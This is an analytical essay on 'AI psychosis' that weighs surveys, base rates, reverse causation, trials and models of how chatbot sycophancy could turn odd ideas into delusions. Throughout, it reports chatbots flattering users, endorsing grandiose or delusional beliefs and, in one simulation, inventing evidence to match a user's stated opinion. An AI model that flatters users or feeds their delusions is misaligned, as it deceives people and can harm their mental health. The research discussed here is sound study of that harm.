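### Asking friends and clinicians

To find cases that hospitals miss, Scott Alexander surveyed readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in 2025 without telling them the subject beforehand. He asked whether they or anyone among their family, co-workers and 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Of 4,156 respondents, 1.7 per cent said yes, reporting 77 cases in total.

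Alexander assumed that each respondent had about 150 such people, or 623,400 in total. Seventy-seven cases among them is a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only a year or so, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000. To test the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers gave a rate of 0.3 per cent for twins, where the true figure is 0.4, and 1.2 per cent for Michaels, where the true figure is 1.3.

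This is a clever check, but people hide psychosis, so their friends are less likely to know about it than about a name like Michael. Alexander accepts that he could count only cases severe enough for friends to notice. His readers are also richer, better educated and keener on AI than most people, and he couldn't tell whether that raised or lowered the figure.

He then sorted the 60 cases that readers had described clearly and that seemed at least roughly to fit:

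| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder | 19 |
| Not previously psychotic, but had a major risk factor, such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factor, and had become eccentric rather than clearly psychotic | 16 |
| No known risk factor, and now seemed fully psychotic | 6 |

The last group made up a tenth of the cases, so Alexander put the rate for people with no known risk factor at 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate is based on only six people, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 2.5 per 100,000, even if everything else in the method is right. Alexander also counted people as having no risk factor if the respondent hadn't mentioned one, and few people know whether a co-worker's uncle had schizophrenia. He offered the result only as an order of magnitude when nobody else had published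 an estimate, and it is reasonable for that purpose.

The Society of Digital Psychiatry surveyed its members early in 2026 and received 97 submissions, according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. Asked whether they had treated anyone whose beliefs or symptoms a chatbot had influenced, 31 of the 93 who answered (33 per cent) said yes. But the write-up describes these 31 as having encountered, directly or through a close colleague, a person using AI "for mental-health purposes". That is a much weaker claim, since it would include a patient who had asked a chatbot for breathing exercises.

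Either way, the survey can't be used to calculate a rate. A psychiatrist who has seen one such patient among a thousand counts the same as one who has seen thirty, and members of a society for digital psychiatry probably ask about chatbots more than most. The survey is better evidence of professional opinion. About 62 per cent of those who answered thought the term "AI psychosis" was misleading but the problem was concerning, and only 8.5 per cent thought the problem was overblown.

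### How many people would fall ill anyway?

Some chatbot users would become psychotic even if chatbots had no effect on psychosis. The pooled rate from studies published between 2002 and 2017 is 26.6 first episodes per 100,000 adults a year, with a margin of error from 22.0 to 31.7. Rates vary greatly by place, and studies that use national registers tend to find higher ones. A round figure of 25 is therefore reasonable and, if anything, slightly low.

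More than a billion people now use AI. If 25 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, about 250,000 AI users would have one annually, or nearly 5,000 a week, even if chatbots were harmless.

Most of these people would use a chatbot only now and then, so their cases wouldn't attract attention. But if one user in a hundred talks to a chatbot for hours a day, that is 10 million people, and 2,500 of them would have a first episode each year by coincidence. In the Italian sample that Pelizza and colleagues studied, 58 per cent of first-episode patients had no earlier contact with specialist mental health services. If the same were true here, about 1,450 heavy users a year would become psychotic without a psychiatric record. Journalists could then find about four new cases a day even if chatbots caused none of them.

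The true number of coincidences could be higher, because young adults have more first episodes than older people. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* reports 96.1 new cases a year per 100,000 men aged about 21 to 39 in one set of primary-care records, compared with 24.7 for men aged about 63 to 81. Across that set and a second one, the rates for younger men and women ranged from 39 to 96 per 100,000. If all 10 million heavy users were in that age group, about 4,000 to 9,600 of them would fall ill each year by coincidence.

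The same reasoning applies to the reader survey. Among the 623,400 people Alexander's respondents knew, about 165 would ordinarily have a first psychotic episode in a year, and others would relapse. The respondents reported 77 cases linked to AI, about a third of them in people who were already psychotic. If half of all newly ill people were using a chatbot, and friends blamed it whenever they noticed, coincidence could account for every case. Nobody knows whether that happened, but it can't be ruled out from the survey alone.

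Milder psychotic experiences, such as briefly hearing a voice or feeling watched, are far more common. About 2 in 100 people have a first one each year, which would be about 20 million people among a billion users. Among teenagers aged 13 to 17, the figure is about 5 in 100. Most people who have these experiences never develop a psychotic disorder, but many might ask a chatbot what was happening to them.

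These calculations explain why many people would fall ill while using chatbots by chance alone, but they don't show that any particular case was a coincidence. Nor do they explain why a chatbot praised the Danish student's plan to save Europe or listed "digital resurrection tools" for Ms. A. Still, more reports of such cases add little to the argument that chatbots cause psychosis until the number of cases exceeds what chance would produce.

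### How large a risk would appear in national figures?

If chatbots cause many new cases of psychosis, the total number of first episodes should rise. In a country of about 340 million people, the size of the United States, an annual rate of 25 per 100,000 comes to about 85,000 first episodes a year. The table shows how much that total would increase under different assumptions, if the people affected would otherwise have had the average risk.

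| Share of the population affected | Their risk is multiplied by | Rise in first episodes | Extra cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in three | 1.1 | 3% | 2,800 |
| One in three | 1.3 | 10% | 8,500 |
| One in a hundred | 2 | 1% | 850 |
| One in a hundred | 4.8 | 4% | 3,200 |
| One in a hundred | 11 | 10% | 8,500 |

The odds ratio for psychosis with daily use of high-potency cannabis is 4.8. If spending hours a day with a chatbot raised the risk as much, and one person in a hundred did it, first episodes would rise by only about 4 per cent. Alexander's estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year would also add about 4 per cent to the ordinary rate.

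Chance alone would not hide such an increase, since it would change a national total of 85,000 by only about 300 from year to year. Other causes change the figures much more. During the pandemic, hospital admissions for psychosis in Ontario rose by 9 per cent among adults and 66 per cent among adolescents, according to research cited in *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on mental health and addictions-related visits*. Rates also change over the long term. A study of 12.2 million people, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*, found that new cases of psychotic disorders among those aged 14 to 20 rose from 62.5 per 100,000 a year in 1997 to 99.7 in 2023. That is a 60 per cent rise, or about 1.8 per cent a year, and nearly all of it came before ChatGPT was released. Over the same period, rates among people aged 21 to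 50 fell by a third to three fifths.

An added 4 per cent would therefore look like two more years of an existing trend among young people, and might not be visible at all among older adults. An increase of 10 per cent within a year or two might stand out, though researchers would still have to rule out changes in drug use, diagnosis and access to care. For chatbots to cause an increase that large, regular use would have to raise the risk by 30 per cent for a third of the population, or heavy use would have to multiply it by 11 for one person in a hundred.

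The study of 12.2 million people stopped in 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for barely a year, so it can't establish whether chatbots have made psychosis more common. In June 2026 Shah and Morrin wrote that population-wide research on incidence was still needed. Such research would be more convincing if it tested whether incidence had changed in the groups that took up chatbots earliest, and whether other psychiatric diagnoses had risen in the same way.

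Sarma, who helped report Ms. A's case, suggests in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* that a chatbot might make an episode happen earlier in someone who would have had one anyway. If chatbot use moved some people's first episodes from 2028 to 2026, there would be more first episodes in 2026 and fewer in 2028 than otherwise. The chatbot would have triggered those episodes without increasing the number of people who ever became psychotic.

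If heavy chatbot use doubled the risk of psychosis, the increase would be too small to appear in national statistics but could still matter. A heavy user's chance of a first episode would go from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 2,000 a year. Among 10 million heavy users, that would mean 2,500 extra people becoming psychotic each year, about as many as would do so by coincidence.

### The wave that never came

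Torous expected a wave of patients at his clinic, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that what doctors see in emergency departments and outpatient clinics seems very different from what people read in the news. His colleagues generally agree, he said, that patients aren't coming to hospital saying AI was the cause. He doesn't deny that true cases exist, and worries that loose use of the label makes it harder to notice the people who may really be affected.

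Cases may go unrecorded because clinicians seldom ask about chatbot use. The Danish student told emergency department staff that some of his ideas came from ChatGPT, and nobody followed it up. Even a specialist clinic can miss the extent of the problem. Six weeks after the 19-year-old patient described by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas began treatment for a first episode, his parents reported that he was becoming more secretive. By then he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 literature review, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but not what they tell it. A doctor who asks only whether a patient uses ChatGPT may therefore not learn about a delusion, such as the belief that the patient is on a secret mission.

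This reply is a good answer to the claim that chatbots rarely worsen psychosis, but a weaker one to the point that there has been no surge in new cases. If chatbots were making large numbers of healthy people psychotic, those people would fill hospital beds whether or not anyone asked what had set off their illness. A clinic that normally sees 100 first-episode patients a year would certainly notice a rise to 200, but not a rise to 104.

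Torous's experience is therefore good evidence that chatbots haven't doubled the number of first episodes, but almost no evidence for or against an increase of a few per cent. It is also compatible with Østergaard's iceberg of hidden cases, because these may mostly be people with an existing illness whose delusions got worse, and who would have been patients anyway.

### Why were so many of the patients in a first episode?

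On its face, Vanderbilt's first-episode figure of 61 per cent looks like evidence that chatbots start psychosis. Only 3 of the 17 patients who had used a chatbot harmlessly were in a first episode, as were only 8 of the 28 who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

The chatbot may have set off some of these first episodes, but Sheffield offered Psychiatric News a different explanation. Early psychosis is confusing and odd, she said, and people want to make sense of it. They are "hungry for answers", and a chatbot provides them at any hour without calling a doctor. Someone who has had schizophrenia for ten years already has an explanation for the voices, even if he rejects it, and may have less reason to ask.

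This behaviour could produce the Vanderbilt result even if the chatbot started no episodes. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients in a first episode and 800 with a longer illness, all of them psychotic before any of them messages a chatbot. If 10 per cent of the first group and 1.6 per cent of the second take their strange experiences to a chatbot and get worse, there will be 20 first-episode cases and about 13 others. First episodes would make up 61 per cent of the total.

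Age and record-keeping probably contribute too. The patients with AI psychosis were younger than the others, and younger people are more likely both to use chatbots and to be having a first episode. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a patient they have never met. They might ask a new patient's parents how he had been spending his evenings but ask a familiar patient mainly about his medication, in which case they would record chatbot use only for the new patient.

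The raters found 18 amplifiers and three catalysts, which supports Sheffield's explanation, though a doctor's notes can easily miss the first weeks of an illness. Sarma thinks it unlikely that a chatbot would trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure. Both explanations could be true of the same patient. A woman who has felt for a month that something is wrong might ask a chatbot about it, get an answer that frightens or flatters her, and become psychotic a year sooner than she otherwise would have.

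## Does heavy use come before the symptoms, or after them?

Young adults with possible early signs of psychosis use chatbots more often than others their age. Heavy use might cause the symptoms, or the symptoms might lead people to use chatbots more. The available studies can't fully separate these explanations, though several show that distress leads people to use chatbots.

### A survey of young Americans

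The main evidence that heavy use and symptoms occur together is a survey by Buck and Maheux (2026), *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. In July 2025 they recruited 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer questionnaires. They analysed responses from 952 of them, after excluding those who failed an attention check or skipped too many questions.

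Each person completed a screening questionnaire about 21 unusual experiences and how distressing they were. Buck and Maheux placed the 267 people (28 per cent) who scored 20 or more in an elevated-risk group and the other 685 in a low-risk group. People in the elevated-risk group were no more likely to have ever used generative AI, but among the 846 people who had, the two groups differed in how often they used it and what they believed about it.

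| Answer | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses AI several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Starts six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
| Usually spends over 30 minutes a session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (could be chance) |
| Sees AI as a therapist | 22.0% | 46.5% | 3.08 |
| Sees AI as a friend | 28.9% | 50.6% | 2.52 |
| AI can reveal that I am special or powerful | 8.8% | 28.2% | 4.09 |
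| AI has shown me how others try to control me | 6.1% | 25.3% | 5.20 |
| I have found hidden truths about the world through AI | 3.6% | 17.8% | 5.76 |
| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 3.1% | 17.0% | 6.32 |

The last four rows come from a set of 16 statements about delusion-like experiences with AI. Depending on the statement, 13.3 to 30.7 per cent of the elevated-risk group agreed, compared with 2.8 to 14.7 per cent of the low-risk group.

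The lack of a clear difference in session length is a little surprising, because many of the reported cases involve hours-long conversations. But the margin of error runs from slightly lower odds of long sessions to double the odds, and the survey didn't distinguish a 40-minute session from an all-night one.

A score of 20 means only that a full clinical interview is more likely to find a problem, not that someone is psychotic or that a psychiatrist would consider them at high risk. A person can reach it with four very distressing experiences or ten mildly distressing ones. *Adverse life outcomes associated with adolescent psychotic experiences and depressive symptoms* reports that interviewers find psychotic experiences in about 5 to 6 per cent of adolescents, far below the 28 per cent who passed the cutoff here. The ages and methods differ, but most of the elevated-risk group were probably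 not in a prodrome. At the rates doctors record for young adults, we would expect fewer than one of the 952 to have a first psychotic episode in a year.

People can also agree with one of the AI statements without being delusional. One of the 16 was that AI systems use people's data to influence world events, which a well-informed person might believe. The screening questionnaire and the AI statements both cover suspicion and special powers, so someone who already thinks people are watching him is likely to score high on both. Someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements in general is also likely to do so. The large odds ratios in the last four rows are therefore weaker evidence about chatbots than they appear. The difference in frequency of use is more informative, because the screening questionnaire has no questions about technology.

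Buck and Maheux asked about use and symptoms on the same day, so they couldn't tell which came first. A woman who began using ChatGPT constantly in March and became suspicious in May would give the same answers in July as a woman who became suspicious in March and turned to ChatGPT in May. A third woman might have developed both the habit and the suspicion after losing her job, which left her with more free time and more worries. The same problem affects *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people in which daily AI users reported more symptoms of depression.

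### How an unnoticed illness raises chatbot use

Reverse causation is especially likely with psychosis because a prodrome can last for months and gives people several reasons to use a chatbot more. *Detecting relapse in youth with psychotic disorders* lists anxiety, low mood, irregular sleep and social withdrawal among the changes that come before psychotic symptoms get worse. People who can't sleep have more hours to fill, at a time when only a chatbot is likely to answer. Those who have stopped seeing friends have fewer people to talk to, and those who sense a strange significance in ordinary events want an explanation.

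Suppose the student who thought remarks on the bus were aimed at him started sleeping badly in January and avoiding his friends in February. In March he asked a chatbot why strangers kept mentioning him, and by April he was writing to it for four hours a night. His parents noticed the chatbot in April and took him to hospital in June. They would honestly tell the doctor that he had been fine until he started using it.

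People turned to technology in this way before chatbots were common. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* describes a small study of the Google searches of 20 people before their first hospital stay for psychosis. Three quarters had searched for information about mental health, and three quarters had typed delusional ideas into the search box. At Vanderbilt, 61 per cent of AI psychosis patients were in a first episode. Julia Sheffield's explanation is that people in early psychosis look to chatbots for answers, as the people in the search study looked to Google.

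Reverse causation can also distort the results of a study that measures chatbot use first and counts psychotic episodes later. Suppose that 10 per cent of healthy young people use a chatbot several times a day, and that early symptoms raise this to 22 per cent, which are about the figures in the American survey. Researchers who recorded use in January and counted first episodes until April would find that frequent users had about two and a half times other people's odds of an episode. This would happen even if the chatbot had no effect, because some of the frequent users already had early symptoms in January.

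Even if early symptoms lead to heavy use, the chatbot could still trigger the psychosis. The student's sleeplessness may explain why he began writing to it, but the conversations might have turned a suspicion he could dismiss into a certainty, or taken away the little sleep he was getting. Without them, he might have recovered by the summer.

### What users and families remember

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. About half came from users and half from relatives, partners or friends. Raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 accounts. The median duration was 12 months for chatbot use and 4 months for symptoms, so use appears to have started well before the symptoms.

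But only 64 accounts gave a length of use and 84 gave a length of symptoms, so the two medians may not describe the same people. The 12 months could also include a long period of ordinary use, such as help with homework, before heavy use began. And people usually date an illness from when they noticed it, which tends to leave out the early symptoms (the prodrome).

The accounts are also poor evidence about psychiatric history. Of the 95 people who described their own experience, 52 (55 per cent) reported a psychiatric diagnosis. Only 8 of the 90 accounts of someone else's experience mentioned one, but the form for those accounts had no question about earlier diagnoses. Morrin and colleagues say their data can't establish cause, and treat the accounts as an early warning.

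### Studies that followed people over time

Researchers can see which comes first by questioning the same people repeatedly. Folk and Dunn did this over 12 months with adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed all four surveys. In each survey, between 26 and 30 per cent of respondents had used a chatbot socially in the previous four months, such as for regular conversation or life advice.

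Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to use chatbots more for company by the next, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months later. If both findings are right, loneliness and chatbot use can each increase the other. But Folk and Dunn measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use no longer predicted feeling more disconnected. The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse, and Folk and Dunn urge caution about both because their analysis was exploratory.

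A study of 3,843 adolescents also suggests that symptoms come first. According to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, anxiety and depression at the first survey predicted dependence on chatbots at the second, but dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression. The adolescents seemed to be using chatbots to escape their distress. Psychosis may not follow the same pattern, since a chatbot that doesn't affect someone's mood could still encourage a strange belief.

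Long studies also lose many of the people researchers most need to follow. Someone who is in a psychiatric ward, or who now thinks the researchers are spying on him, is unlikely to answer a follow-up survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to question them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, but only 439 people (37 per cent) answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for possible differences between those who dropped out and those who stayed, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers.

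Earlier research on games and computers shows why it helps to follow people for many years. *Trajectories of Adolescent Media Use and their Associations with Psychotic Experiences* (Paquin, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used data on children in Québec from infancy to age 23 and found a weak link between adolescent media use and later psychotic experiences. McGill University's *Study finds weak link between adolescent media use and psychotic experiences* adds that one group already had more mental health problems and trouble with other people before adolescence. Paquin thinks games may have helped this group cope. Researchers who began following them at 15 might have blamed the games for some of those difficulties.

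### Trials that assigned the chatbot at random

Random assignment rules out reverse causation. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the first large trial, run by a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI. The team asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and spent less time with other people.

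However, Fang and colleagues randomised only what people talked about and whether the chatbot replied in text, in a neutral voice or in a more emotionally engaging one. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was just over five minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, much less than in most of the reported cases of psychosis. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial that included people who didn't use a companion chatbot, found no overall effect on loneliness or social health after three weeks with the companion app Replika.

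*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on chatbot warmth. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations to make versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

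People who talked to the warmer versions became more attached than people who talked to the colder ones. Their sadness when conversations ended was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want the chatbot more but like it less, which Kirk and colleagues regard as a sign of dependence. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

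Warm versions also raised belief that AI is conscious by about 5 points out of 100. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no such effect. This is good evidence that how a chatbot behaves over several weeks can change what people believe. The finding is relevant to the reported cases because AI consciousness was the most common theme in the delusional accounts Morrin and colleagues analysed, appearing in 47 of 102. But most people in the trial still thought AI was not conscious, and a small average change in opinion is very different from a delusion.

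None of these trials measured psychosis. The closest measure comes from *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,284 users of Ash, a mental health app. Users rated how much they agreed that "I have special abilities that others do not", an item from a questionnaire on psychotic experiences. The average was 2.19 out of 4 at the start and 2.18 after four weeks. Use was much heavier than in the trials, with a median of about 84 minutes a day, though this may include time when the app was open but idle.

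This is mildly reassuring about Ash, but the study had no comparison group, and two of the four researchers listed the company that makes Ash as their only employer. The study would also have missed anyone who became too ill to answer the final questionnaire. An average can hide a rare reaction. If one of the 1,284 users had gone from the lowest score to the highest, the average would have risen by about 0.002. Ash is designed for mental health support, so the result may not apply to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT.

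### Why an ordinary trial would miss it

Even with a perfect test for psychosis, a trial would need to be very large. At the usual rate of about 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, researchers would expect 0.04 episodes in a four-week trial of 2,000 people, so they would have to run it about 25 times to see one case on average. If the chatbot doubled the risk for half the participants, researchers would still need about 17 runs.

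To have a good chance of detecting a doubled risk of psychosis, a trial would need to follow roughly 180,000 people for a year, with half assigned to talk to a flattering chatbot for hours a night. No ethics committee is likely to approve deliberately exposing that many people to a possible cause of psychosis.

Milder outcomes are more practical to study. Since about 2 in 100 people have a first mild psychotic experience each year, a year-long trial with about 1,100 people in each group could probably detect a doubling of that rate. To avoid assigning anyone to heavy use, researchers could recruit people who already use a chatbot for hours a day and randomly give half of them a less agreeable version or help to cut down. If the chatbot contributes to psychotic experiences, that half should have fewer of them. But that result would not show that chatbots also cause full psychotic episodes.

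### Studies that could settle the order

Linking chatbot logs to medical records would let researchers study full episodes without running an experiment. Birnbaum, Wen and colleagues (2020) did something similar on a small scale in *Identifying emerging mental illness utilizing search engine activity*, using 405,523 internet searches from 105 people, 36 of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder. Chatbot logs would show when a person's use rose and when they first mentioned a strange belief. Medical records might show an earlier visit about insomnia or anxiety.

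Such a study would have to be large. If one person in a hundred is a heavy user, a study of five million people would include 50,000 heavy users. About 12 of them would have a first episode each year if heavy use had no effect, and about 25 if it doubled the risk. Participants would also have to agree to share their conversations, and people who are becoming paranoid may be the least willing to do so.

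To guard against reverse causation, researchers usually exclude people who already have symptoms at the start. Narita, Yamasaki and colleagues (2024) did this in *Association Between Problematic Online Gaming and Subsequent Psychotic Experiences in Adolescents*. Of the 1,722 adolescents who had no psychotic experiences at 14, 55 had them by 16. Researchers can also exclude episodes in the first year or two after they measure use, since many of these episodes were probably already developing. Excluding early episodes works well for something that acts slowly, such as years of cannabis use. But if a chatbot set off an episode within weeks, researchers would exclude that episode and could miss a real effect.

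Comparing the same person at different times avoids some of these problems. If a man's suspicions grow in the weeks after heavy chatbot use and fade in other weeks, his genes and childhood can't explain the difference, because they haven't changed. Paquin and colleagues have studied media use and paranoia over time in people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. For chatbots, researchers would need daily records of use, sleep and suspicious thoughts, because a bad night could increase both use and suspicion the next day. Records of other late-night activities would also help. If web searches and video watching rise just as sharply before an episode, the person is probably awake and searching for answers, and the chatbot in particular is less likely to be the cause.

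Changes to the chatbot might provide the clearest evidence, because a user's early symptoms can't affect when a company releases a new model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it soon acknowledged was too sycophantic. If such a model can set off psychosis, first episodes among its heavy users should rise after its release and fall after its withdrawal. If heavy users are mostly people who were already falling ill, the number of first episodes should stay about the same, although more of the delusions might concern AI.

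Morrin and colleagues analysed accounts in which most of the 86 dated cases began between April and September 2025. This fits the first prediction but only weakly supports it. The support group began collecting accounts in August 2025, when people were most likely to report recent problems. Chatbot use was also growing quickly, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory of past conversations that April, which could have had its own effects. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days. Among 10 million heavy users, only about 27 would ordinarily have a first episode in four days, and nobody has the records to tell whether more did.

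A chatbot company could run a better test by randomly assigning users to more or less agreeable versions of a model. With the users' consent, it could then use their health records to check whether the group with the less agreeable version had fewer first episodes of psychosis. This would show whether the chatbot's agreeableness made a difference, but not whether heavy use would be harmless with a model that never flattered anyone.

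## By what steps could a conversation turn an idea into a delusion?

Even if a trial found fewer psychotic episodes among people using a less agreeable chatbot, researchers would still have to explain how agreement had made anyone ill. A conversation might persuade a person of something false, keep them excited and awake, replace talking to people who would have objected, or strengthen a feeling that ordinary events contain messages meant for them. These processes could work together, but who falls ill and what would help would depend on which ones were involved.

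### From homework to a fixed belief

The best-known account comes from Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, who based it on cases reported in the press. As Tong and colleagues retell it, a person first uses a chatbot for practical tasks, then asks it more personal questions. The chatbot agrees with the person's ideas and builds on them. The person's beliefs drift away from what other people accept, until one belief becomes fixed. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, add that the early, useful answers create trust, and that people share odd ideas more readily when they don't expect to be judged.

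The case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no psychiatric diagnosis, closely matches this sequence. He used ChatGPT for his son's school assignment, and within three weeks he was convinced he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. By then he was anxious, paranoid and barely sleeping or eating. He had spent more than 300 hours talking to the chatbot, about 14 hours a day.

Repeated agreement from a chatbot could convince even a sensible person of an unlikely idea. Suppose a man wonders whether he has found a pattern in prime numbers that would break the encryption banks use. He gives the idea a 1 per cent chance, so the odds are 1 to 99. He assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong, so each agreement should double the odds. After seven agreements they are 128 to 99, or about 56 per cent. After ten he is 91 per cent sure.

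His sums are correct, but he is wrong about the chatbot. If it would have agreed with him whether or not he was right, its agreement is no evidence, and he should still give the idea a 1 per cent chance. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, point out that a chatbot will probably say yes both to someone who asks whether films are getting longer and to someone who asks whether they are getting shorter. Even with an honest adviser, seven agreements that all rest on the same judgement should count as one.

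The result depends heavily on how much weight the man gives each reply. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a warm tone, memory of past conversations and long, fluent answers all make a chatbot seem more reliable, so that each statement shifts the user's beliefs further. If the man thought agreement was five times as likely when he was right as when he was wrong, his confidence would pass 50 per cent after three replies instead of seven. People with psychosis tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence, so they might need fewer replies than most people.

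### Can a rational person spiral?

Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this result. If a chatbot chooses examples to fit a user's guess, and the user mistakes them for a fair sample, the user becomes more confident in that guess whether or not it is true. Across many users, beliefs therefore don't move closer to the truth on average, even though people who happened to guess correctly become surer of it.

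In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Over three rounds, each participant stated a guess and received another set from a chatbot. Among participants using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9 per cent found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the sets came from a random list of even numbers, 29.5 per cent found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points because the sets kept failing to fit people's guesses. This is good evidence that selective examples can make people overconfident, but the task took about five minutes, participants had little at stake, and overconfidence about a number puzzle falls far short of a delusion.

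Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated longer conversations with a user who updates her beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require. She is considering a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe, and at first thinks them equally likely. In each of 100 rounds she states an opinion, and the more strongly she believes an answer, the more likely she is to state it. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial reply reports one of them at random. A sycophantic reply reports whatever evidence best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it. The user assumes that every reply is impartial.

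Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent sure of the false answer. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and it happened in half of all conversations when every reply was. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled the user less often.

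They also tried two remedies. A chatbot that could report only true evidence misled fewer users, but it still misled some because it could choose which truths to mention. Warning users about sycophancy also helped. They soon learned to discount a chatbot that flattered them nearly all the time, but one that did so in half its replies was harder to detect. This fits the cases of Brooks and Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. Both kept believing even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them.

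The simulation explains polarisation better than it explains how a far-fetched idea takes hold. In the model, each reply multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 1.5. To become 99 per cent sure of the false answer, a user who starts at 50 per cent needs 12 more replies supporting it than opposing it, while one who starts at 1 per cent needs 23. The second user would state the false answer only about once in a hundred rounds, and the rest of the time the same flattery would push her towards the truth. An unlikely idea can take hold only if something, such as hope, excitement or grief, makes the user keep returning to it. Ms. A, the patient who looked for her dead brother, had an obvious reason to keep asking about him.

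### Do the two sides influence each other?

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, propose that user and chatbot reinforce each other's statements. They simulated 300 conversations about a worrying event at work and found that paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. But GPT-4o-mini played both the chatbot and the user, so the simulation can't show how a person would respond.

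In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), Mehta, Moore and colleagues looked for the same pattern in real conversations. They collected 390,447 messages from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots, and used a language model to label each message that endorsed a delusion. They estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another, and how quickly that effect faded.

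A statistical model in which the chatbot influenced the user fitted the messages much better than one in which it didn't. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot's replies, while the chatbot had a weaker but longer-lasting effect on users. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence on what it wrote. On average, earlier delusional messages from the chatbot roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional. A chatbot writes each reply from the conversation so far, so once it has called a user a prophet, later replies tend to build on that. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that flatters only occasionally could still sustain a delusion through a long conversation, and starting a new chat with no memory of the old one should weaken the effect.

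The order of messages can't prove that one caused another, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. A man who became elated for an hour might send several delusional messages, and the chatbot's replies in between would seem to predict the later ones even if they had no effect on him. The labels were also imperfect, since about a third of the user messages that the language model marked as delusional did not seem delusional to most human raters. All 19 people had given their logs to a study of harm, so the results may not apply to people who had similar conversations and stayed well.

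### Excitement and lost sleep

A chatbot could also make someone ill by raising their mood. Østergaard has suggested that a chatbot can mirror a user's elation and increase it, which might help bring on or sustain mania. Hudon and Stip describe the proposed effects as higher mood and self-esteem, impulsive behaviour and grandiose thinking. For example, a woman might write at midnight that she has had an amazing idea for a school, and the chatbot might reply that it could transform education. She writes back faster and more boldly, the replies match her tone, and at four in the morning she is drafting a letter to the education minister.

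She is then too excited to sleep, and lost sleep can itself set off mania and psychotic symptoms. As she becomes more grandiose, she has more to write about and less reason to stop, so she sleeps even less the next night. An excited friend might have had the same effect on her, but would have needed to sleep, while the chatbot can keep replying all night.

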